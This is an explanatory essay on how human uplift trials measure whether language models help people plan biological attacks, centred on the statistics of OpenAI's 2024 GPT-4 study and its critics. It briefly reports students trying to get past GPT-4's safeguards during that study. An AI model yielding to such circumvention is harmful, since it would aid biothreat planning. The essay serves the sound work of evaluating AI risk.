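# Whether human expert studies deserve gold-standard status as evidence of AI risk

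## What human expert studies are and what "gold standard" means

Human expert studies are experiments in which people attempt a demanding or dangerous task, some with an AI system and some without, and specialists usually score the results. The most common type is the human uplift study, which measures uplift, the improvement in people's performance caused by access to AI. Researchers normally decide at random who gets the AI. Much of this work tests whether language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make it easier to plan or carry out an attack with biological weapons.

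Developers and governments rely on these studies because cheaper tests no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. Language models now outscore human specialists on many written biology tests, including in virology, and a test that every strong model passes is little help in deciding which of them are dangerous. A high score also doesn't show whether a person with the model can do something they could not do with a search engine, which is what a safety team most needs to know. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that decision-makers increasingly rely on human uplift studies, citing the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the UK AI Security Institute's account of its own evaluations. Most uplift studies are randomized controlled trials (RCTs). The paper also says that a poor study can produce false confidence in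 a dangerous model or needless restrictions on a useful one.

Organizations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper with 33 recommendations for studies of this kind, collects these uses. RAND, a US research institute, applies the word to any increase in human performance from AI access. The UK AI Security Institute uses it with bad actors and real-world harm in mind. OpenAI rarely uses it, and when it does, it means improvement from one model version to the next. RAND's broad sense is the most useful for comparing studies, provided that each study states what the people without AI could use.

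"Expert" is also ambiguous, because specialists fill different roles in these studies. Participants attempt the task, and they may be experienced scientists, students or novices. Graders are subject-matter specialists who score the participants' work. Other specialists take the same test as the model, and their average score becomes the human baseline, which a model must exceed to be said to "beat experts". A study can go wrong if participants have little in common with real attackers, graders disagree with each other, or baseline experts are few, hurried or outside their speciality. *Principles and Guidelines* adds that many current danger thresholds refer to expert-level work without specifying whether the expert has AI help.

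### From recruitment to result

As an invented example, suppose a team wants to know whether a chatbot helps biology students work out why a harmless laboratory procedure failed. The team recruits 100 students, and a computer randomly splits them into two groups of 50. One group gets the internet and the chatbot. The other, called the control group, gets only the internet, and the team uses its results to estimate how the first group would have done without AI. The split is random because if students chose their own group, the keen AI users would mostly choose the chatbot, and the team couldn't separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of keenness. This method is called random assignment.

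The choice of control changes what a study measures. Paskov and colleagues found that some teams allow the control group only basic internet search, while others let it consult human experts or use other software. The same chatbot could therefore show a large uplift in one study and none in another.

After a day's work, the team removes names and group labels from the answers so that the graders do not know who had the chatbot. The graders mark each answer as workable or not. The students know whether they had the chatbot, so their expectations of AI may account for some of any difference between the groups. In the AI group, 20 of 50 students (40 percent) succeed, compared with 12 of 50 (24 percent) in the control group. The estimated uplift is 16 percentage points.

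Some or all of that difference could be luck. A confidence interval gives a range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, and the method behind the usual 95 percent interval would capture the true value in 95 percent of repetitions. Here the interval runs from about minus 2 to plus 34 percentage points, so the chatbot might slightly hinder students or more than double their success rate. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the chatbot made no difference. Here it is about 0.09, and since most fields require less than 0.05, the team would have to report no statistically significant effect. *Principles and Guidelines* calls for less than 0.005 before anyone announces a new causal claim. Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a significant effect when an effect of a given size exists. If the chatbot raised the success rate from 24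 to 40 percent, a trial of this size would detect the effect only about 40 percent of the time.

A bigger trial would narrow the interval, but it would not fix a study that compares the wrong things. Methodologists classify such flaws by the type of validity they weaken.

Internal validity is the degree to which the measured difference comes from the AI. If a dozen control students secretly use a chatbot, the two groups' results converge and the trial understates the uplift. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expects much more of this cheating than in a drug trial, where the control group usually can't get the drug. The AI can also change while researchers are working with it. Another interviewee, preparing a cybersecurity study, noticed that nominally the same model had begun refusing many more requests, and the team could no longer access the earlier version.

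External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, settings, times and models. The students' 16 points may not carry over to a trained microbiologist, or to the model the company releases six months later.

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. If graders give high marks to fluent, confident answers, and a chatbot makes students' answers more fluent, their scores rise even though they are no better at fixing an experiment that goes wrong.

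These goals conflict. The team could stop the cheating by keeping everyone in a supervised room for a day, but the task would then be even less like a real project, which would involve weeks of unsupervised work. Paskov and colleagues conclude that no single design is best in every respect.

### Two meanings of one phrase

In diagnostic medicine, a gold standard is a reference test. For example, a pathologist looks at tissue from a lump under a microscope and decides whether the lump is cancer. Doctors then judge a cheaper test, such as a scan, by how often its results match the pathologist's. When the results differ, doctors count the scan as wrong.

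In research on treatments, "gold standard" refers to a method's rank. Many schemes for grading evidence put the randomized controlled trial at the top, above studies that only observe who took a treatment and who recovered, because random assignment removes the suspicion that the groups differed from the start. This use of the phrase is partly promotional. The methodologist Hammersley quotes advocates who call random assignment the gold standard of the social sciences, then lists researchers who have made similar claims for participant observation, in-depth interviews and mixed methods.

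Reference tests and trials are called gold standards for different reasons. A reference test qualifies because it closely observes the fact in question, as when a pathologist examines tissue. A trial qualifies because its design isolates a cause, whatever outcome the researchers chose to measure, so a team could run a flawless trial of whether chatbots improve essays about virology and learn nothing about whether anyone can grow a virus.

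Writing on AI shifts from one sense of "gold standard" to the other without marking the change. In a mostly cautionary paper, Paskov and colleagues describe RCTs as medicine's gold standard "for establishing causal relationships", which is the ranking sense. In the same passage, they fault benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which developers score models, because benchmarks alone "poorly predict downstream impacts", and they credit human uplift studies with measuring the causal effect on people directly. This treats the human study's result as what a benchmark should predict, which is close to the reference sense. As a result, one of their interviewees complained, readers treat a measurement of how well people use today's AI for a given task as if it showed how well people would do after the model's release and a few years of practice.

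A trial can also sometimes serve as the reference for checking other methods. *On randomized experimentation in education* (Raudenbush, 2018) describes a well-known case from the 1980s, in which 79 Tennessee schools randomly assigned kindergarten pupils and teachers to small or large classes. Because of the random assignment, other researchers could later use the data to estimate how much teachers differ in their effect on learning. Their estimate agreed with those from cheaper studies without random assignment, which Raudenbush counts as some support for the cheaper methods. The check made sense because both methods estimated the same quantity. With AI risk, a benchmark and an uplift trial may both measure performance on a set task, but neither measures what a malicious person would manage in the world, which is what we want to know. It is hard to say what could serve as the reference instead.

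### What randomization secures

The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright argues against the ranking sense in *Are RCTs the Gold Standard?* (2007), which divides methods into those that clinch a conclusion and those that only vouch for it. An ideal RCT clinches its conclusion by deduction. If all the other causes of success have the same distribution in both groups, and success is more frequent in the treated group, then the treatment must have raised the chance of success for at least some people in the trial. Cartwright grants that this is a real virtue, but several other methods also clinch their conclusions, including derivation from established theory, so RCTs have no unique claim to be the gold standard. The conclusion also can't be more certain than the least certain premise.

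The deduction holds only for the people enrolled in the trial. Applying the result to a new population requires further assumptions, the simplest being that the same causes operate there and that the relevant kinds of people occur in the same proportions. Cartwright imagines a treatment that strongly helps one kind of person and equally strongly harms another. The trial comes out positive if the first kind is in the majority, but the average effect reverses in any population where the second kind is. The trial provides no information about which kind is in the majority in other populations. "Here rigor gives out," she writes, and people fall back on the sort of fallible judgement that advocates of RCTs wanted to avoid.

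Her argument implies that, in the ideal case, a positive result is conclusive but a null result is not, because equal success rates may hide gains for some people and losses for others. Suppose a chatbot helps students who can spot its mistakes and misleads those who cannot. A trial with the right mixture of the two would show no average effect, even though a group of only the skilled students would gain a good deal. This is a problem for AI safety because "no difference" is the finding a developer would want to cite when it releases a model.

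Eleven years later she returned to the subject with the economist Angus Deaton. Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, begin with what a trial delivers even for its own participants. In slightly simplified notation, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes is

Y₁ − Y₀ = B + (S₁ − S₀)

where Y₁ and Y₀ are the average outcomes with and without the treatment, B is the average effect on those who received it, and S₁ − S₀ is the gap between the groups in everything else that affects the outcome, such as skill or prior knowledge. Randomization makes that gap zero on average, over endless imaginary repetitions of the draw. It does not make the gap zero in the one draw that a team carries out. If 10 of the 100 students in the invented trial are exceptionally able, a random split will put seven or more of them in the same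 group about one time in three. Deaton and Cartwright therefore separate an unbiased estimate, which is right on average, from a precise one, which is close to the truth. They do not deny that statisticians can allow for bad draws, since the width of a confidence interval reflects that risk and larger samples reduce it. They object to the belief that randomization has already balanced the groups.

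The second half of their paper, which matters more for AI, is about applying a trial's result in a new setting. A cause usually works only when certain other conditions, which they call support factors, are in place. Programmes that pay parents to send their children to school and to clinics have succeeded in many countries because schools and clinics there are within reach. They argue that someone who extrapolates without understanding why a treatment works is like Bertrand Russell's chicken, which concludes from months of being fed that the farmer comes each morning to feed it, until he kills it at Christmas. In an uplift study, the support factors would include equipment, time, money and enough background knowledge to use the advice. The organisers provide some of these, and a real attacker might have more or fewer of them.

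Both authors accept that trials have uses, such as serving as proof of concept by showing that a treatment can work somewhere. A clearly positive uplift study seems best read the same way, as showing that AI helped these people with this task.

Defenders of randomization have responded sharply. The econometrician Guido Imbens wrote *Better LATE Than Nothing* (2009) in reply to an earlier paper by Deaton. He argues that wherever an experiment is feasible, no other design is as credible, and that a credible estimate for some people is more useful than an estimate for everyone that can't be believed. In *Comments On* (2018), his direct response to Deaton and Cartwright, Imbens says the turn to experiments and other careful designs has made empirical economics much more reliable, and he worries that their paper will undo some of that progress. In *Being a statistician means never having to say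 you are certain* (2018), the statistician Stephen Senn accuses Deaton and Cartwright of repeating invalid criticisms of randomization, though he likes their discussion of generalizing much better.

Raudenbush's defence is the most helpful here because it also covers what happened after the Tennessee trial. Small classes there raised reading and mathematics scores. Partly because of that result, California spent about a billion dollars on smaller classes statewide, and the effort came to be seen as a failure. Districts had to find teachers quickly for thousands of extra classrooms. Many of the new recruits were apparently unskilled, and richer districts seem to have lured good teachers away from poorer ones. Random assignment had made the teachers in the trial's small and large classes equally good on average, but the statewide policy removed that condition. Raudenbush still thinks Tennessee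 produced the best study of class size ever done, and he holds that when researchers deliberately introduce something new, random assignment often decides whether their causal claim is credible. He concedes that generalizing from such studies "will often be somewhat speculative".

So critics and defenders disagree mostly about how much to trust the estimate for the people in the trial. They largely agree that the estimate alone doesn't show what would happen elsewhere. Imbens, too, imagines a Californian official reading studies of class size from Tennessee, Israel and Connecticut, and advises that each should shift the official's expectations somewhat but none should settle the matter. Giving people a chatbot in a study is a deliberate intervention of the kind Raudenbush has in mind, and the case for assigning it at random is strong. Releasing a model to the public looks more like the California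 case, because people share techniques, get better at using the system and combine it with other tools, while a trial of a few dozen people over a few days holds all of that constant.

### A census of sixteen studies

Paskov and colleagues have come closest to a census of this field. In July and August 2025 they interviewed 16 practitioners who had each run, or were running, at least one uplift study of a language model. They found participants through a quick literature review and by asking interviewees for more names (snowball sampling). They approached 53 people, so about 30 percent took part, though the paper gives 32.08 percent, which would be 17 people. Interviews lasted 30 to 70 minutes, and two team members independently coded each transcript for recurring themes.

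The conversations covered 16 distinct studies.

| Feature | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Published | 9 |
| Under review | 4 |
| Not expected to appear, for proprietary or security reasons | 3 |
| Randomized, with an AI group and a control group | 15 |
| Mainly about biology or biological risk | 6 |
| Aimed at least partly at worst-case misuse | 7 |
| Subject specialists on the research team | 12 |
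| More than 1,000 participants | 3 |

Samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A trial that split 110 people into two equal groups would be barely larger than the invented one above, which would have missed a 16-point effect more often than not. The comparison is rough, because a study gets more information from the same number of people if it gives each person several tasks or scores answers on a scale. Most teams recruited whoever they could reach through partner organisations, social media or direct invitations. Samples gathered this way provide no statistical basis for conclusions about any wider population, let alone about would-be attackers.

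The interview study also has weaknesses. Its 16 studies are those that willing interviewees had worked on, so the proportions in the table describe this group and may not hold for the field. Fourteen of the interviewees worked at US institutions and 13 were men. The study includes no measure of how closely its two coders agreed. Omitting this is accepted practice in qualitative research of this type, but it leaves readers unable to check how consistent the coding was. RAND, which also issued the paper under the title *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, warns that its working papers may not have gone through formal peer review. The interviews are now more than a year old, and the models have changed a great deal since.

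The most serious gap is that only one interviewee worked at an AI company, despite repeated attempts to reach others. The authors attribute this to limits on what company staff may disclose, and think it unlikely that companies are doing little of this work. If they are right, the census has the poorest coverage of the studies closest to release decisions. Outsiders know those studies mainly from the reports developers publish with their models. One interviewee said it is often hard to tell from such a report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a whole project.

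## OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 and biological threat planning

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested whether GPT-4 helped people find and assemble information about biological threats. OpenAI published the study in enough detail for outsiders to argue about the statistics. Newer models replaced GPT-4 long ago, so the result is poor evidence about today's risk. The case is still useful because OpenAI and its critics drew opposite conclusions from the same scores, mostly due to a disagreement about which statistical test to run.

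OpenAI wanted the study to serve as a "tripwire", a test that would warn the company when a model began to give a malicious person more than they could already find online. OpenAI called such studies "gold-standard human subject evaluations" but did not say what it meant by "gold-standard".

### Design and scores

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each cohort to use the internet alone and half to use the internet plus GPT-4, making four groups of 25. The students were more educated and experienced than planned, with a median age of 25, and OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general.

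Students used standard GPT-4, equivalent to gpt-4-0613, with its safeguards in place, while experts used a research-only version that answered dangerous questions. Neither version could browse the web or use other tools. By one automated count, about 10 percent of the student conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1 percent of the expert ones, and some students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the safeguards. Any comparison between the cohorts therefore mixes the effect of expertise with the effect of using a model that refused less often.

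The study divided a biological attack into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote one task for each stage, to be completed entirely in writing. Each task involved a different agent and process, so that no participant could combine the answers into a plan. Everyone attempted all five tasks in random order, in a supervised session of up to five hours, and the median participant in each cohort finished in a little over three.

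The team recorded five outcomes for each task. Three were scored from 1 to 10: accuracy (whether the answer contained the key steps), completeness (whether it contained the details needed to carry them out), and innovation (whether it offered a new approach). The other two were the time taken and the participant's own rating of the difficulty. A Gryphon specialist with a doctorate in virology scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. A second specialist confirmed the scores, and a language model checked them again. Confirming a score is easier than producing one independently, so this procedure is weak evidence of how closely two separate graders would have agreed.

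The accuracy score also gave participants who missed an early step no credit for more advanced steps in the same category, on the reasoning that the early failure would have stopped everything after it. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected that someone who made one early mistake and got the rest right would score about the same as someone who knew nothing. If GPT-4 mainly helped with later steps, the scores would understate that help.

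The average gains were as follows.

| Gain with GPT-4, in points on the 10-point scale | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

OpenAI states these averages in its text without confidence intervals. It found no clear effect on innovation, time or perceived difficulty. It had doubts about the completeness gains because people with GPT-4 wrote longer answers, while people using only the internet may not have written down every detail they found. However, some participants in the GPT-4 groups never used the model, which would lower the measured gains. OpenAI defended leaving use optional by arguing that real attackers might also ignore a helpful tool.

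### Fifty tests and a footnote

OpenAI used one-sided t-tests to check whether chance could explain the gains. A t-test compares the gap between two averages with the gap that chance alone would tend to produce, and a one-sided version tests only for improvement. The team ran a separate test for each combination of five outcomes, five tasks and two cohorts, for a total of 50.

Fifty tests create many opportunities for a false alarm. Suppose GPT-4 made no difference to anything. At the usual threshold of 0.05, each test would still have a 5 percent chance of coming out significant. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

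1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. With 50 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05 / 50 = 0.001, and the chance of any false alarm drops back to about 5 percent. None of the differences in the study was significant at the corrected threshold, and a rank-based test gave the same result.

The correction also makes real effects easier to miss. If the true gain were half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average), a one-sided test at 0.05 with 25 people in each group would detect it a little over half the time. At 0.001, the test would detect it less than one time in ten. OpenAI acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects. Cost and time limited the study's size, and so did safety, because each extra participant is another person who has spent hours studying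 biological threats.

A smaller invented example shows how the choice of test can determine whether a result is significant. A team gives two groups five tasks. The chatbot group does somewhat better on each, with a p-value of 0.067 every time. With five tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05 / 5 = 0.01, so none of the results is close to significant. Then the team averages each person's five scores and compares the groups once. Good and bad luck on single tasks partly cancels out in the average. If scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, a moderate tendency for people who do well on one to do well on the other, the p-value for the averages is about 0.026. That result is significant, because a single test needs no correction.

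OpenAI concedes in a footnote that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not adjusted for multiple comparisons, "this difference would be statistically significant". The footnote is attached to a sentence about both cohorts, so it is unclear which cohort OpenAI means.

### The case against the correction

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, based his objection on that footnote. He argued that statisticians use Bonferroni to guard against fishing expeditions, in which a researcher with no clear hypothesis tries many comparisons and reports whichever one looks interesting. He said OpenAI's study needed no correction because its whole purpose was to test one obvious hypothesis, that GPT-4 makes people more accurate. In his view, the company had underreported, probably by accident, a result that it should have treated as significant. Walsh, describing the dispute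 a few weeks later, wrote that the results in general would have been significant without the correction, which is more than the footnote supports.

Marcus seems right to focus on whether the model helps overall, since that is what a safety team wants to know. The Bonferroni correction is badly suited to answering that question because it is designed to guard against a false positive in any of 50 separate claims. It is also stricter than necessary when outcomes rise and fall together, as the accuracy and completeness of the same answer presumably do.

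However, he chose his test after seeing the results. OpenAI does not claim to have named total accuracy as its main outcome in advance, and there were other reasonable candidates. The company tried one itself, counting how many of each person's answers scored at least 7, and then at least 8, because it considered answers near the top of the scale the worrying ones. Experts with GPT-4 had more such answers, and OpenAI calls the effect "moderately large", but the difference was not statistically significant, unlike the one he found in total accuracy.

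Some of Marcus's supporting arguments are weaker. He points out that on all five tasks, more experts reached the high-score threshold with GPT-4 than without it, and compares this to five coin flips all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But coin flips are independent, and these results are not, because the same people did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to include more skilled biologists, it would tend to do better on every task for that reason alone. With a correlation of 0.5 between tasks, as in the invented example, the GPT-4 group would lead on all five by chance about one time in six.

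He also singles out the formulation task, where 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 "succeeded", compared with 1 of 25 without it. Success here means a score of at least 8, although in OpenAI's scheme only a 10 represented successful completion. If GPT-4 made no difference and the same five experts would have reached 8 anyway, random assignment would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17 percent of the time. He also picked this striking comparison out of ten, a practice that corrections for multiple comparisons are meant to discourage. He concludes that experts are a much greater worry than non-experts, but he overlooks that the non-experts were using a model that sometimes refused to help them.

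The data suggest that an unguarded model gives experts a modest gain, but they are not enough to establish one. OpenAI's own interpretation is similar: access to such a model may increase experts' ability to find information about threats. Marcus wanted a larger group of experts and a single preregistered test, which would have resolved most of the dispute.

### Showing that an effect is small

OpenAI summarized the study as showing that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift". A newsletter item titled *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* went further, saying that the model was no more risky than online search. A non-significant test supports neither claim. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that such a result can arise because there is no meaningful difference, or because the study was too small or too noisy to detect one. The mistake is common. Lakens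 (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", almost all of which relied on non-significance alone. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, on a later laboratory trial, more carefully treats a non-significant result as grounds for some confidence that there was no large effect.

In a safety decision, the mistake also misplaces the burden of proof. An ordinary significance test assumes no effect unless strong evidence shows otherwise. This is reasonable when a drug company wants to show that its product works, because uncertain results weaken the company's case. But when an AI developer uses the same test to argue that a model is safe, uncertainty helps the developer, and a smaller study produces more of it. Yet a false alarm causes some delay and unnecessary safeguards, while a missed danger could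 kill a great many people.

OpenAI wrote in 2024 that false negatives may be much worse than false positives because they make a tripwire unreliable. By June 2025, its executives expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk tier for biology, according to Fortune (2025). In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI rejected waiting for a biological threat event before deciding how strong its safeguards should be.

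A team could loosen the threshold and treat a p-value of 0.2, for example, as a warning. This would catch more real effects but also raise more false alarms, and a result that missed even the looser threshold would not show that the effect was small. The standard way to show that is equivalence testing. The team first chooses a margin, the size below which an effect would be too small to matter. It then checks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption that the true effect is at least that large. The full procedure uses two one-sided tests, one against an upper margin and one against a lower. At the usual threshold, this amounts to checking whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between the two margins.

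A safety team worries only about gains that are too large, so it needs only the test against the upper margin, a variant Lakens also describes. Medical researchers use the same logic in non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new drug is worse than the standard one by no more than a stated amount. For AI, the team would aim to show that people with the model outperform people with the internet alone by no more than the margin. If the true gain is at or above the margin, the team will wrongly declare the model safe at most 5 percent of the time.

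Suppose the margin is half a point on a 10-point scale, and the team runs both tests, each one-sided at 0.05. The tests have four possible outcomes, shown here with invented intervals.

| 90% interval for the gain | Evidence of any gain? | Evidence that the gain is below 0.5? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 to 0.3 | No | Yes | Any gain is too small to matter |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | Yes | Yes | A real gain, but a small one |
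| 0.2 to 1.4 | Yes | No | A real gain, possibly a large one |
| −0.3 to 1.2 | No | No | Unresolved |

OpenAI's expert result belongs in one of the bottom two rows, depending on whether one accepts the correction. The interval for expert accuracy must contain the estimated gain of 0.88, so its upper end is above 0.88 and the study could not have excluded a gain of that size. If the footnote refers to the experts and to the same one-sided test, the 90 percent interval lies somewhere between 0 and 1.76. "At most mild" is then true only if the upper end of that interval counts as mild. The students' gain of 0.25 is below the half-point margin, but to pass the test, their individual averages would need a standard deviation of only about half a point, which seems implausibly small.

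Equivalence tests also need many people. Lakens calculates that, even if the true effect is zero, a team needs 28 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of excluding effects of 0.8 standard deviations in either direction, and 191 per group for effects of 0.3. Testing only the upper margin reduces these numbers to roughly 20 and 140, compared with the 25 people per group in OpenAI's study.

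The hardest step is choosing the margin. Researchers studying back pain can base it on what their patients report. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of a 100-millimetre pain scale, on which patients start to report feeling slightly better at a difference of 9 millimetres. Biological threat studies have no equivalent, and OpenAI admitted that it did not know how much additional access to information would be dangerous. Lakens suggests that psychologists with no better guide use the smallest effect their resources allow them to detect. This would be a bad rule for AI developers, because they could get a lenient margin by running a small study.

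Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) later set a numerical threshold for material uplift, at 10 percent of the scale's range, in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. On OpenAI's scale from 1 to 10, that would be 0.9 points, slightly more than the experts' gain of 0.88. A gain counts as material only if, in two separate comparisons, it reaches the threshold and is statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. Under this rule, a study too small to settle whether there is material uplift still ends with a finding of none.

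## The replication crisis and the arithmetic of small samples

Psychologists relied on small human studies long before AI developers did, and in the 2010s they began to test how well their results held up. The Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three psychology journals and published the outcome in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015). Before collecting data, each team chose one key result to test, usually from the last study in an article. It used the original materials where available, asked the original authors to comment on its plan, and registered the plan publicly. The median original result rested on roughly 54 observations, close to the 50 people in each of OpenAI's two cohorts.

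Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported a positive result, and 35 of those (36 percent) came out significant again in the same direction. The replications had an average power of 92 percent to detect effects of the size first reported, so about 89 should have succeeded if every original effect had been real and accurately measured. The average effect, measured as a correlation (where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one), fell from 0.40 to 0.20. Half of the results in cognitive psychology replicated, compared with a quarter in social psychology, possibly because cognitive psychologists more often test the same people under both conditions, which gives more power for the same number of participants.

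A failed replication does not prove that the original finding was false. The 92 percent figure assumes that the original studies reported the correct effect sizes. If the true effects were about half as large, many replications had much less power than planned, and some failed to detect real effects.

Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*, alleged three statistical errors and held that the data were consistent with high reproducibility. They also argued that departures from the original methods had biased the replications toward failure. Their evidence was that replications did worse when the original authors had not endorsed the plan. The blogger deevybee (2018) objected that authors may withhold endorsement for other reasons, and that some supposed non-endorsers had never answered. Lakens (2016) thought Gilbert and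 colleagues had misinterpreted one of the project's measures, whether the original effect fell inside the replication's confidence interval. But he also thought the project had probably been wrong to use that measure, since there is no reliable benchmark for a good score.

Members of the collaboration replied in *Response to Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"* (2016) that the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, but that neither was yet warranted. Gilbert and colleagues welcomed the rejection of the pessimistic conclusion, although the collaboration's members had rejected Gilbert's optimistic one in the same sentence.

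In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers in 54 journals, in fields from economics to education. About half of the papers (49 percent) replicated by the usual test of statistical significance, but the rate ranged from 29 to 75 percent across thirteen definitions of success. The drop in effect sizes is harder to dispute. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, and in 80 percent of papers the replication found a smaller effect than the original. Some decline was inevitable because the team selected only positive results, and chance tends to inflate the effects in such results.

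### What luck does to a small study

Low power can produce this pattern without any misconduct. In 2013 Button and colleagues estimated the typical power of neuroscience studies. They collected the field's meta-analyses from 2011, each of which pools many studies of one question, according to Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017) in *Power-up*. They treated each pooled effect as the true effect and calculated the chance that a study of median size would detect it. Across 49 meta-analyses covering 730 studies, the median power was 21 percent, compared with the conventional target of 80 percent. For brain imaging it was 8 percent, according to *Opportunities for increased reproducibility and replicability of developmental neuroimaging*.

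Nord and colleagues object to summarizing a whole field with one number. When they recalculated power for all 730 studies, the median was 11 percent for studies linking single genes to traits and 50 percent for psychology, and some studies had excellent power. Studies from meta-analyses that found no effect also pulled down the overall median, because power to detect an effect close to zero is close to 5 percent however many people take part. Without those studies, the median rises to 30 percent. But if journals published mainly positive results, the pooled effects are too large, and true power was lower than either team calculated.

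To see what low power does, suppose that access to an AI system truly raises the share of people who complete a task from 20 to 30 percent, and that a team tests 20 people in each group. The standard error is the typical distance between the observed gap and the true one:

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 20 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 20) ≈ 0.136

The standard error of the gap is 13.6 percentage points, more than the true gain of 10. In the usual two-sided test, the observed gap must be about 1.96 standard errors, or 27 points, to be significant. The true rates would give, on average, 4 successes without the AI and 6 with it, but a significant result needs about 4 and 10. Even if a trial of this size measured the gain exactly, the result would not be significant.

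Larger groups reduce the problem, but slowly.

| People per group | Power | Smallest significant gap | Average significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11% | 27 points | 33 points |
| 50 | 21% | 17 points | 22 points |
| 100 | 38% | 12 points | 16 points |
| 290 | 80% | 7 points | 11 points |

A study with 50 people per group has the same power as Button and colleagues' median for neuroscience. Paskov and colleagues' median study, with 110 people, would have about 23 percent power if they were split evenly into two groups. Active Site's laboratory trial, with 153 people, would have about 30 percent with the same split.

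The last column of the table shows what Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the exaggeration ratio. With 20 people per group, the average significant gap is 3.3 times the true one. They also calculate the chance that a significant result points in the wrong direction. Here it is about 3 percent, so roughly one significant result in 30 would suggest that the AI makes people worse at the task. If the AI raised success only from 20 to 25 percent, the chance would be about one in seven. Generally, exaggeration is a problem when power is below 50 percent, and results in the wrong direction are a problem when it is below 10 percent.

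Both calculations need an assumed true effect, and Gelman and Carlin insist on taking it from outside the study because luck may have inflated the study's own estimate. They apply this to a survey of 2,972 people, which found that the most attractive parents had a daughter first 56 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for everyone else. They expect any true difference to be well below one percentage point, based on earlier research on sex ratios. Even if it were a full point, a statistically significant result from that survey would overstate it eightfold on average and have a one in five chance of being in the wrong direction. Smaller effects require larger samples, and nearly 3,000 people were too few for this one.

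*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that these numbers are of little use for designing a study or interpreting its results. It recommends alternatives such as the critical effect size, the smallest observed effect that could reach significance, which is 27 points in the example. Gelman himself says in *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016) that he would not typically use the tools directly, because he would rather not summarize evidence by significance at all. Whichever number a team reports, a reader who sees a large uplift in a very small trial should expect the true uplift to be smaller.

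### How often a significant finding is true

Researchers also test ideas that are simply wrong, and some of these reach significance by chance. In 2005 John Ioannidis, who studies research methods, published a formula for the probability that a significant finding is true. Its basic version is

PPV = (power × R) / (power × R + α)

PPV stands for positive predictive value, the probability in question. R is the odds that a hypothesis is true before anyone tests it, and α is the significance threshold. Suppose a field tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true and 800 false. R is then 200/800, or 0.25. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the calculation for studies with 80 percent power is

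(0.80 × 0.25) / (0.80 × 0.25 + 0.05) = 0.80

and for studies with 11 percent power it is

(0.11 × 0.25) / (0.11 × 0.25 + 0.05) ≈ 0.35

The false hypotheses produce 40 significant results whether power is high or low. The true ones produce 160 with high power but only 22 with low power, so most significant findings in the low-power field are false.

This version of the formula assumes that researchers run one planned test and report it honestly. Szucs and Ioannidis, in *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power*, write that how far to trust a significant finding depends on experimenter bias as well as power and prior odds. A fuller version of the formula includes bias. If biased analysis or reporting turned one in ten would-be null results into significant ones, the probabilities would drop from 80 to 59 percent and from 35 to 26 percent.

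Much of that bias can arise when researchers choose how to analyze the data after seeing it. In the AI trial, the team might have to decide whether a half-finished task counts as a success, whether to exclude someone who never opened the chatbot, and whether to adjust for laboratory experience. Each choice may be defensible, but if the team tries several combinations and prefers the one that gives a clear answer, the p-value will understate how often chance alone would produce such a result. The dispute over OpenAI's fifty tests arose from such a choice.

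The choice of analysis can change a result even when no one is seeking a particular answer. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026) took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five researchers independently reanalyse the original data for each. Only 34 percent of the reanalyses matched the original result to within 0.05 standard deviations. With a tolerance four times as wide, the figure rose to 57 percent. Conclusions varied less than the numerical results, with 74 percent of reanalyses reaching the original conclusion, 24 percent finding no effect or being inconclusive, and 2 percent finding the opposite effect. An ordinary confidence interval omits this uncertainty because it is calculated from a single analysis.

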